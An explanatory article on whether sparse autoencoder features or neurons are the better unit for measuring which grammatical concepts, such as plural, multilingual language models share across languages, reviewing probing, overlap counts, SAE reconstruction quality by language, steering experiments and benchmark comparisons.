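# Sparse autoencoder features as the unit for locating concepts in multilingual language models

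## Concepts, directions and languages inside a model

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with a single set of learned weights. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what such networks compute internally, have long wanted to know how much of that computation is shared across languages. Grammatical number is a convenient test case. English marks the plural in "the dogs", French in "les chiens" and Turkish in "köpekler", with the ending "-ler". Researchers can test whether a model reading these phrases represents "plural" with one internal variable or with a separate one for each language.

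Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, give a practical reason for asking whether languages run on the same machinery inside a model. If they do, an experiment or a correction that works in English has a good chance of working in Turkish; otherwise, it may fail there. To tell whether the languages share one variable or use three, researchers must first decide what counts as a variable. The obvious candidate is a single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, but many researchers now prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Choosing between these units requires some knowledge of the vectors.

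### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words ("köpekler" might become "köpek" and "ler"), and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Because of attention, the numbers at "chiens" can reflect the article "les" in front of it.

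Layers do not overwrite each other's results. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For one token after L layers it is

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding, and a_k and m_k are what the attention part and the MLP of layer k contribute. The total x is the token's activation vector at layer L. Llama 3.2 1B, the small Meta model that Martins and Dunn (2026) study in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 160 activation vectors, about 330,000 numbers in all.

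Whatever a layer adds to the vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. By the middle layers, the vector at "chiens" can therefore encode that the word means "dog", that it is plural and masculine, and that the text is French.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" to mean a single dimension of any hidden vector in the model, such as number 1,507 of 2,048. In the residual stream these dimensions are arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect one of them to represent a concept such as "plural". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the neurons' values but not the model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the axes inside an MLP are special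 because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

### Concepts as directions

A direction in the 2,048-dimensional space does not depend on the choice of axes. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as plural corresponds to a direction φ in this space. According to Barez and colleagues, this implies that adding a multiple of φ to an activation vector x should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and that the projection φ·x should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present in x. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that much of the idea's appeal probably comes from word vectors of the early 2010s, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

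The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, so that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …. This is false as a general law. The survey lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, whose vectors form a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. These don't refute the weak form, which holds that only some concepts are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is too easy to defend, since any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They want researchers to state each claim for one model, one place in the model, one concept and one dataset. There is some support for a claim this specific about grammatical number, since earlier work found plurality, among other concepts, to be linear in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B. That result covers one layer of one model and leaves the multilingual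 question open.

### A concept, its values and the language of the text

Brinkmann and colleagues use "concept" for a variable, such as number, and "concept value" for the values it can take, such as singular and plural. The distinction matters across languages because the variables do not match one to one. Chinese has no grammatical number, Slovene has a dual for pairs of things, and Finnish has many more cases than German. Whether plural is shared is therefore a more precise question than whether number is shared, but even the narrower question has no answer for a language that lacks the category.

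The language of the text is another variable. "Les chiens" and "köpekler" are both plural, but a model that represents this shared property must also distinguish their languages, or it would continue a French sentence in Turkish. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) showed how a model can do both in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They computed the average activation vector for each of 88 languages in XLM-R, an older model that fills in masked words in 100 languages. Then they took text in one language, shifted its vectors by the difference between that language's average and the target language's, and projected them onto the main directions of variation in the target language. The share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%. The axes that encoded token position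 and part of speech were similar across languages.

Roughly, then, the vector at "chiens" is *dog* + *plural* + *French*, and replacing *French* with *Turkish* leaves the other two terms unchanged. Martins and Dunn found that the language term does not fade in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, contrary to what several earlier studies had suggested. They took the same sentences from European Parliament proceedings in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged each sentence's activation vectors, and checked which language's overall average was nearest. They found that 98% or 99% of sentences were nearest to their own language's average in each of layers 1, 8 and 16.

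They conclude that language, more than content, organises every layer. This settles less of the opening question than it seems to, because if a representation is a sum of terms, a large *French* term is compatible with a *plural* term that is identical in all languages. Treating representations as sums assumes that the language term can be changed without affecting the others, which is not obvious for languages that share words, scripts and ancestry. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats that independence as something to test.

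### What a linear probe can and cannot tell

Researchers usually look for a concept value with a linear probe. They keep the model frozen and collect its activation vectors x from sentences labeled, for example, singular or plural. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for plural and negative for singular.

For example, with vectors of three numbers instead of 2,048, a probe might have w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0. If the vector at "dogs" is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.8, which a logistic regression converts into an 86% probability of plural. If the vector at "dog" is (0.1, 0.8, 0.4), the score is −0.4 and the probe classifies the word as singular. Only the part of x along w affects the score, so the direction of w is a candidate for "the plural direction". Brinkmann and colleagues fitted one such probe for each pair of concept and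 language. They used residual-stream vectors from layer 16 of two models with eight billion parameters each, summed over all tokens in a sentence.

A probe's high accuracy shows that a model's representations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with grammatical number. The study trained small networks to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in which every subject was singular, so number could not help with the task. A probe still read subject number from the resulting sentence vectors with 76% to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77% to 82%, for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

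Part of the explanation was that the networks started with ready-made word vectors. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on number fell from 72–77% to 67–70%. These networks were small and predate today's transformers, and the probe had its own hidden layer, so the exact figures do not carry over. But the same reasoning applies, because a probe can detect information left over from an earlier stage of processing, or something that merely correlates with the concept, such as word frequency.

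A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as "black piece" or "white piece" were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes that classified them as "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. The information was in the vectors, but under a different description from the one researchers first tried. Grammatical categories may fit a model's vectors just as badly as black and white did.

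Researchers test whether a model uses a unit by intervening on it. In ablation, they set the unit's activation to zero while the model runs and observe how the output changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the unit. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the unit, because a second copy of the same information may be enough to preserve the output.

### Counting what two languages share

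Suppose that a researcher has ranked neurons by how informative they are about plural, separately for each language. The top four for English are numbers 12, 87, 301 and 455; for French they are 87, 301, 455 and 600. A standard measure of the overlap between two sets A and B is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The lists share three neurons, and five different neurons appear in at least one of them, so the Jaccard index is J = 3/5 = 0.6. The index runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Some papers instead report the fraction of one list that also appears in the other, which here would be 3/4, or 75%. For two lists of k items with m in common, the Jaccard index is m/(2k − m), which is lower than this fraction, m/k, unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common.

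In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same neurons encode grammatical categories across languages. They covered 43 languages and 14 categories in XLM-R and a similar model, m-BERT, and picked the 50 most informative neurons for each category in each language. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these, or ten neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of only 0.11. This is still more than chance, since two random picks of 50 from m-BERT's 768 neurons would share about three. Grammatical number was one of the categories with the most sharing, with statistically significant overlap in 40% to 74% of language pairs, depending on the model.

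In a study like this, "shared" and "separate" are counts of units, and the count can change with the choice of unit. Suppose a model has just two neurons, and its directions for English plural and French plural are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The first neuron has the largest component in English plural and the second has the largest in French plural, so comparing the top neuron of each language gives an overlap of 0. Rotating the axes by 26.6 degrees, which makes no difference to behaviour in a residual stream, changes the coordinates to (0.89, −0.45) and (0.89, 0.45). The first neuron now has the largest component in both languages, so the overlap is 1. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6 in both cases.

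Studies of real models that use other units give a different kind of answer. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained a direction in the residual stream for each language. They trained it so that swapping the component along it between a sentence about "the man near the cabinet" and one about "the men near the cabinet" would switch the model's verb between "is" and "are". They then applied the direction from one language to sentences in another. The swap kept part of its effect, significantly above the controls, in all four models they tried. It kept more of its effect between languages with similar syntax, so the answer is a matter of degree.

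Gidi and colleagues mapped which attention heads, the parallel subunits of a layer's attention part, matter for putting the verb in the right form in 29 languages. The maps were similar among languages that inflect the verb for person and number, and much less similar for languages such as Chinese that do not. English, which adds "-s" only in the third person singular, came closer to the inflecting languages in exactly those cases. Sharing was higher when they measured the contrast between two competing verb forms than when they measured support for the correct form alone, so the result depended on the measure even though the unit was the same. The neuron study's lower figure of 20% cannot be attributed to the unit alone, because that study used older models than the other two and measured overlap in lists, while the others measured transfer and correlation.

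## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

Counts of shared neurons depend on the choice of axes for a model's vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem by learning its own directions from the vectors. Rotating the residual stream and the SAE's directions together would leave every feature's activation unchanged on every token.

### Encoder, decoder and error

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x of n numbers and computes M feature activations, where M is usually several times larger than n. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

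f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b

The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero and leaves none negative. Row i of W_enc holds the encoder weights of feature i. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction v_i, a vector of length 1. The reconstruction x̂ is almost never exact, so Brinkmann and colleagues write the full decomposition with an error term:

x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + f_M(x)v_M + ε(x)

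Here b is a vector that is the same for every token, and ε(x) is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The equation resembles the sum of concept directions in the strong linear representation hypothesis, but the v_i may not be concept directions, because training uses no labels such as "plural" or "French". Researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature corresponds to such a concept.

### The training loss and its variants

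Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, grows as more features become active, and λ sets how much error we accept for a sparser code. Without S, an SAE with M = 2n could rebuild x perfectly by using one feature for the positive part of each neuron and one for the negative part, and we would learn nothing from it.

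The earliest SAEs for language models used σ = ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, S = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M. The length of the decoder directions is fixed because training could otherwise lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every v_i.

The penalty also makes activations too small. If x is exactly 2v₁, the loss for using feature 1 with activation f is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4 the SAE settles on 1.8, although the right answer is 2. Three later designs try to remove this bias:

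- **Gated SAEs** compute two numbers per feature. One determines whether the feature is active and the other determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, so it no longer pulls the strength down.
- **TopK SAEs** keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. They need no sparsity penalty, but k is the same for an easy token and a hard one.
- **JumpReLU SAEs** give each feature a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.6 stays 0.6. The penalty is the number of active features itself, whose average over tokens is L0. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximate one.

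In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the penalty instead grows with the squared distance from a target number of active features, which lets researchers choose L0 in advance. Lieberum and colleagues report that human raters found features from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs about equally interpretable. All three designs still favor codes with few active features, which can cause feature absorption, where a general feature does not fire because a more specific one does.

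### Three concepts in two neurons

A small example shows how a vector can hold more concepts than it has coordinates. Take a model with two neurons and three concept directions, 120 degrees apart:

- French: v₁ = (1, 0)
- plural: v₂ = (−1/2, 0.87)
- past tense: v₃ = (−1/2, −0.87)

Suppose a token expresses only the plural concept, with strength 2, so x = 2v₂. The neuron values are then (−1, 1.73). Neither value identifies the concept, because the first neuron takes part in all three concepts and the second in two. The simplest encoder computes ReLU(v_i·x) for each concept. The three dot products are −1, 2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2v₂, which equals x.

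This works because only one concept is active. The dot product of any two different directions here is −1/2, so each reading equals the concept's true strength minus half the total strength of the other two. If the token is both French and plural, each with strength 2, the code is (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right concepts at half their strength. If French has strength 2 and plural only 0.5, the plural reading is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the code omits plural. When all three concepts are equally strong, x is (0, 0) and no encoder can recover them.

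Real models have far more dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example. Dozens of concepts can therefore be active together with only modest interference, although thousands could not.

A trained encoder can also do better than ReLU(v_i·x). Suppose it computes the plural activation with the weights (0, 1.15) instead of v₂. These weights are perpendicular to v₁, so French no longer affects the result, and the token with French at 2 and plural at 0.5 now gets the correct plural activation of 0.5. However, past tense interferes more, because it now subtracts its full strength instead of half. The change is worthwhile if plural tokens are more often French than in the past tense.

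### Firing rule, decoder direction and label

In this last case, the encoder weights for plural point 30 degrees away from its decoder direction. Most current SAEs allow this difference. Lieberum and colleagues set the encoder weights equal to the decoder directions at the start of training, then let the two change separately. "The plural feature" can therefore mean the rule that determines when the feature fires, the vector it adds to the reconstruction, or the description that a person or a language model has given it. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned object a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concepts a model is thought to contain, but many papers use "feature" for both.

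Different experiments rely on different meanings of "feature." A count of features active in both French and Turkish uses only the firing rule. Steering, in which researchers change a model's output by adding a multiple of v_i to the residual stream, uses only the decoder direction. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team gives an example in which all three meanings agree. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and one of its most active features was labeled as Chinese. When the team suppressed that feature's direction, the Chinese text disappeared.

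The label is the weakest of the three. To write one automatically, researchers collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. If these texts are nearly all English, the summary cannot show how the feature behaves in Serbian. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this in Gemma-3-27B. Serbian has two native scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other letter by letter. Karne chose features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the sentence's content.

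These features failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on a rewording in English. Karne treats this gap as an upper bound because English helped to select the features. The comparison between scripts is cleaner because the selection used neither Serbian version. The features failed to fire on Cyrillic sentences up to 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin letters. A label such as "plural nouns" is therefore a guess about when a feature fires, and it is least reliable in the languages that a cross-lingual study most needs to test.

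### How well an English dictionary rebuilds other languages

Brinkmann and colleagues used gated SAEs for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a model trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. Each SAE has 32,768 features, which is eight times the length of the activation vector (an expansion factor of 8). The SAEs were trained on activations from 250 million tokens of The Pile, a large, mostly English text collection.

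To find out whether such a dictionary also works for other languages, they replaced the model's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The standard score is

loss recovered = (L_reconstructed − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

L_original is the model's normal prediction loss, L_reconstructed is its loss when it runs on x̂, and L_zero is its loss when the vectors are all zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. For Llama-3-8B the results were:

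| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.929 |
| English | 0.926 |
| Indonesian | 0.921 |
| German | 0.903 |
| Dutch | 0.900 |
| Japanese | 0.876 |
| Finnish | 0.858 |
| Turkish | 0.852 |
| Chinese | 0.812 |

The dictionary works outside English, and French scores slightly higher than English, but the unrecovered share is 7% for English, 15% for Turkish and 19% for Chinese. Neither script nor kinship with English explains the order, since Indonesian scores above German, and Japanese above Finnish. Finnish and Turkish both build long words out of many endings, which might make them harder to reconstruct, but nine languages are too few to tell.

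These scores make the reconstructions look better than they are, because almost any reconstruction beats a model running on zeros. If the normal loss is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12, a score of 0.926 means a loss of 3.2, and the model gives the correct next token about half its usual probability. A score of 0.812 means a loss of 4.3 and about a sixth of the usual probability. The real losses also differ between languages, so the scores are hard to compare exactly. Lieberum and colleagues report the increase in loss instead. Of the kinds of text they tried, their SAEs for Gemma 2 did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect that the mostly English training text is the cause.

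### What the error could hide

A count of features leaves out anything in the error ε(x), which could make the measured overlap between languages too high or too low. Suppose a model has a separate direction for the Turkish plural. The training loss is averaged over mostly English tokens, so using a feature for that direction would reduce the loss by almost nothing. The Turkish plural therefore stays in the error, the only active features are ones that Turkish shares with English, and the measured overlap is too high. If the plural direction is instead shared but weaker in Turkish, it may fall below the feature's threshold there, which makes the measured overlap too low. Loss recovered cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

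When Brinkmann and colleagues change a feature to steer a translation, they leave the reconstruction error ε(x) unchanged. This avoids damaging the model with a poor reconstruction, but anything the SAE missed still reaches the later layers.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a signal that an SAE appears to miss. They gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of translation prompts, one asking for English and one for another language. At about layer 16 of 34, they copied the vector at the last token of the English-target prompt into the other prompt. In the layers where the effect set in, 76% to 97% of the outputs switched to English. They then tried to get the same result with three to seven features per layer that they had checked by hand, removing those tied to the original language and adding those tied to English. The share of English outputs stayed between 0% and 5%.

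The reconstruction was good, with an error at most about a tenth of the vector's length. Yet the 50 most relevant decoder directions accounted for only about half of the switching direction at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80% at layer 13. The signal may be in the reconstruction error or spread over hundreds of features. Qian and Scherrer point out that another dictionary or another way of choosing features might find it. Either way, the result is a problem for counting features, because a direction with a large effect on the output language did not yield a short list of features to count.

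### The open dictionaries and their training text

Most researchers no longer train their own SAEs. Google, the Qwen Team and *Llama Scope* (2024) provide trained SAEs for every layer of several open models, and multilingual studies increasingly rely on them.

| Dictionaries | Models | Type | Features | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million | Same mixture as Gemma 3's pretraining text |
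| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama, a mostly English collection |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK, k = 50 or 100 | 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |

These dictionaries differ widely in quality on multilingual prompts. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity at the last token of their prompts, as 1 minus the length of the error divided by the length of x. It was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen-Scope and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama Scope. At 0.26, the error is about three quarters as long as x. The training text may be one cause of these differences, but the dictionaries also differ in width and design, and the last token may not be typical. An overlap computed with Llama Scope on such prompts would describe only a small part of what the model represents.

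Some SAEs are deliberately trained on multilingual text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses TopK SAEs that EleutherAI trained on RedPajama-v2, a web collection in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. These SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines about 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia with articles from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. Determining what the extra languages contribute requires comparing two SAEs that differ only in whether their training data includes those languages.

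Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Multilingual Steering by Design*. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and an otherwise identical set on Wikipedia text split equally among 21 languages. They trained each SAE on about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language for the multilingual SAEs. For each language, they averaged the feature activations, subtracted the average for all other languages, and used the difference, w, to steer translations into that language.

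Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that multilingual training consistently improves steering, but their results are more mixed. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 14, the output was in the intended language 54% of the time with the multilingual SAE and 52% with the English one, and translation quality was nearly equal. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, the multilingual SAE gave somewhat better translations but produced the intended language less often than the English one (57% against 61%). Steering with Llama Scope almost never produced the intended language. They attribute this partly to Llama Scope's English-heavy training text, but their own English-only SAE did well in the same model, so the text cannot be the whole explanation.

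The small differences are less surprising once one works out what the steering does. The procedure adds αw to the feature activations, decodes them, and puts the original error back:

x′ = W_dec(f(x) + αw) + b + ε(x) = x + α W_dec w

The vector W_dec w is the average reconstruction in the target language minus the average reconstruction in the others. The experiment therefore tests how well a dictionary rebuilds the average difference between languages. An English dictionary can rebuild that difference with any mixture of features, even if it has no feature for Turkish or for the plural. Showing that multilingual training changes which features two languages share would require measuring that overlap directly in the same pair of SAEs.

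## Why features are used instead of neurons

An SAE leaves part of every activation vector unexplained, and that part tends to be larger in Turkish or Chinese than in English. Neurons have no such error, and reading them requires no extra training. Researchers who prefer features anyway usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. Most neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things.
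2. Changing a polysemantic neuron disturbs several concepts at once, so researchers cannot assign the effect to one of them.
3. SAE features come closer to one concept each.
4. Overlap counted in features is therefore better evidence of shared concepts than overlap counted in neurons.

The evidence is solid for the first step and thinner for the later ones.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

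In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued against using neurons as the unit of analysis. The standard example comes from *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

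Such mixtures are unsurprising in the residual stream, because Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) see little reason to expect concepts to line up with its axes (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). But Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer inside an MLP, where the axes are not arbitrary. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons there is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, as with the three concepts that shared two neurons in the earlier example.

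Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most tokens. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom occur together, so the model can use one neuron for both and rely on other neurons to tell them apart. A language that makes up a small share of the training text is a good candidate for sharing neurons, since it rarely appears at the same time as the other concepts they represent.

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. If each feature used only ten neurons, the average neuron would contribute to about 78 features. This calculation illustrates how many features could share a neuron, but the figure of 4,000 is not independent evidence of superposition, because researchers choose the dictionary width.

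Polysemantic neurons are avoidable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The parts of these models that handled simple test tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. But the constraint made the models less capable, and developers train widely used multilingual models without it.

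### Changing one neuron changes several concepts

Suppose that a vector has two neurons and that the model represents *plural* along (0.6, 0.8) and *Korean* along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are perpendicular. A token with plural at strength 2 and Korean at strength 3 has the vector (3.6, −0.2), and the same token in the singular has (2.4, −1.8). There are three ways to remove plural from the first vector:

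| Intervention | Plural afterwards | Korean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Set the first neuron to zero | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| Give the first neuron its value from the singular token | 1.28 | 2.04 |
| Subtract 2 along the plural direction | 0 | 3 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes almost everything it encodes. Copying its value from a sentence that differs only in grammatical number removes less, but still weakens Korean more than plural. If the model then makes an agreement error, either change could be the cause. Moving along the plural direction leaves Korean unchanged here. In a model with superposition, it would also change Korean a little, because the directions would overlap slightly.

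In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared features with neurons on a task where the aim was to remove one concept and keep another. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

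Marks and colleagues then removed the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy. Gender accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, and profession accuracy rose to 89%. Removing the 55 neurons with the largest effect lowered gender accuracy to only 73% and raised profession accuracy to 76%. When a person read the features and chose which ones to remove, without using the balanced labels, the results were as good as with the automatic choice. They gave up on the same procedure for neurons because essentially none were interpretable.

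The experiment shows a clear advantage for features, but it does not quite show that removing neurons damages other concepts, because accuracy on profession rose whether features or neurons were removed. A more direct reading is that gender was spread over many more than 55 neurons. Removing several hundred might have eliminated it, and any damage to profession would have become visible only then.

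### Isolating a known variable

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, had a different result. This benchmark tests how well interpretability methods can isolate one variable inside a model. One task uses facts about cities. If an intervention replaces only the country that the model associates with Paris, the model should name the new country when asked, but its answers about the continent and the language should stay the same.

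They tested neurons and SAE features the same way, using labeled examples to learn a mask that selects which units to copy from another prompt. The neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, and the features came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For comparison, they also trained new directions for each variable (distributed alignment search) and, separately, copied the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of interventions with the predicted outcome, averaged over layers.

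| Variable | Model | Trained directions | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Language of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
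| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Features did slightly worse than neurons on the facts about cities and much worse on the quiz. These results count against the claims that researchers cannot isolate a concept with neurons and that features are closer to single concepts.

The result is less damaging to features than it first appears. A mask can select any number of neurons, and a large set can isolate a variable even if every neuron in it is polysemantic, because the unwanted effects partly cancel. Such a set is a poor basis for counting because no single neuron in it represents the variable. The trained directions also outperform the neurons in every row. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that directions not aligned with individual neurons are generally better units than neurons. Their evidence supports using directions but indicates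 that SAEs often fail to find the right ones.

SAEs also performed poorly against simple baselines in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues for steering a model's output. That result is mainly evidence about decoder directions, and less about the rules for when a feature fires, which an overlap count uses.

Defenders of SAEs usually reply that better methods require researchers to know the concept in advance. Marks and colleagues make this point about methods that start from curated examples, which are unsuited to finding mechanisms that nobody expected. The argument is weaker for grammar than for most subjects, because linguists have already labeled number, case and tense in dozens of languages. Researchers can therefore train a plural direction for each language and test whether it transfers, as Boguraev and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. Features add a list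 of other concepts that two languages might share, including ones that nobody has labeled.

### Whether a feature stands for one concept

The most direct evidence that features are less polysemantic than neurons comes from human ratings. Marks and colleagues showed raters the texts on which a unit was most active and the words it made more or less likely. The raters scored each unit's interpretability from 0 to 100:

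| How the units were chosen | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 53 |
| Largest effect on subject-verb agreement | 30 | 62 |
| Largest effect on the biography classifier | 36 | 82 |

Raters found features much easier to interpret than neurons, and the gap was largest for the features that matter to a task. But a high rating means only that a person could find a pattern in the examples, and that pattern may not cover everything the feature does. Marks and colleagues recruited the raters, who were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, through a course's chat channel. The raters often described a feature by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, which they would need to notice in a study of "plural" across languages.

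Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by asking whether a dictionary with random parts would also pass the usual tests. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared a normal SAE with three restricted ones. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second had decoder directions that could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had fixed, random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

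The results for one type of SAE, with about 160 features active per token, were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe score measures how well a concept, such as a profession or the language of a text, can be detected from the single most relevant feature. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a city without altering the others, much like the city task in MIB.

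Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the normal SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its random starting values. They explain the good probing scores by arguing that, with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches a dictionary for "plural" features could likewise find ones that match only by chance.

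They summarize the baselines as matching fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The random decoder comes closest on probing, and the decoder that stays near its random start comes closest on editing. The latter is also much less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to that point. That is a close match in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

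The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for counting overlap, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. Only about 30% of its features had descriptions that predicted their activity more than 70% of the time. So the learned firing rules do seem to contain real information, even if the usual scores are a poor way to prove it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

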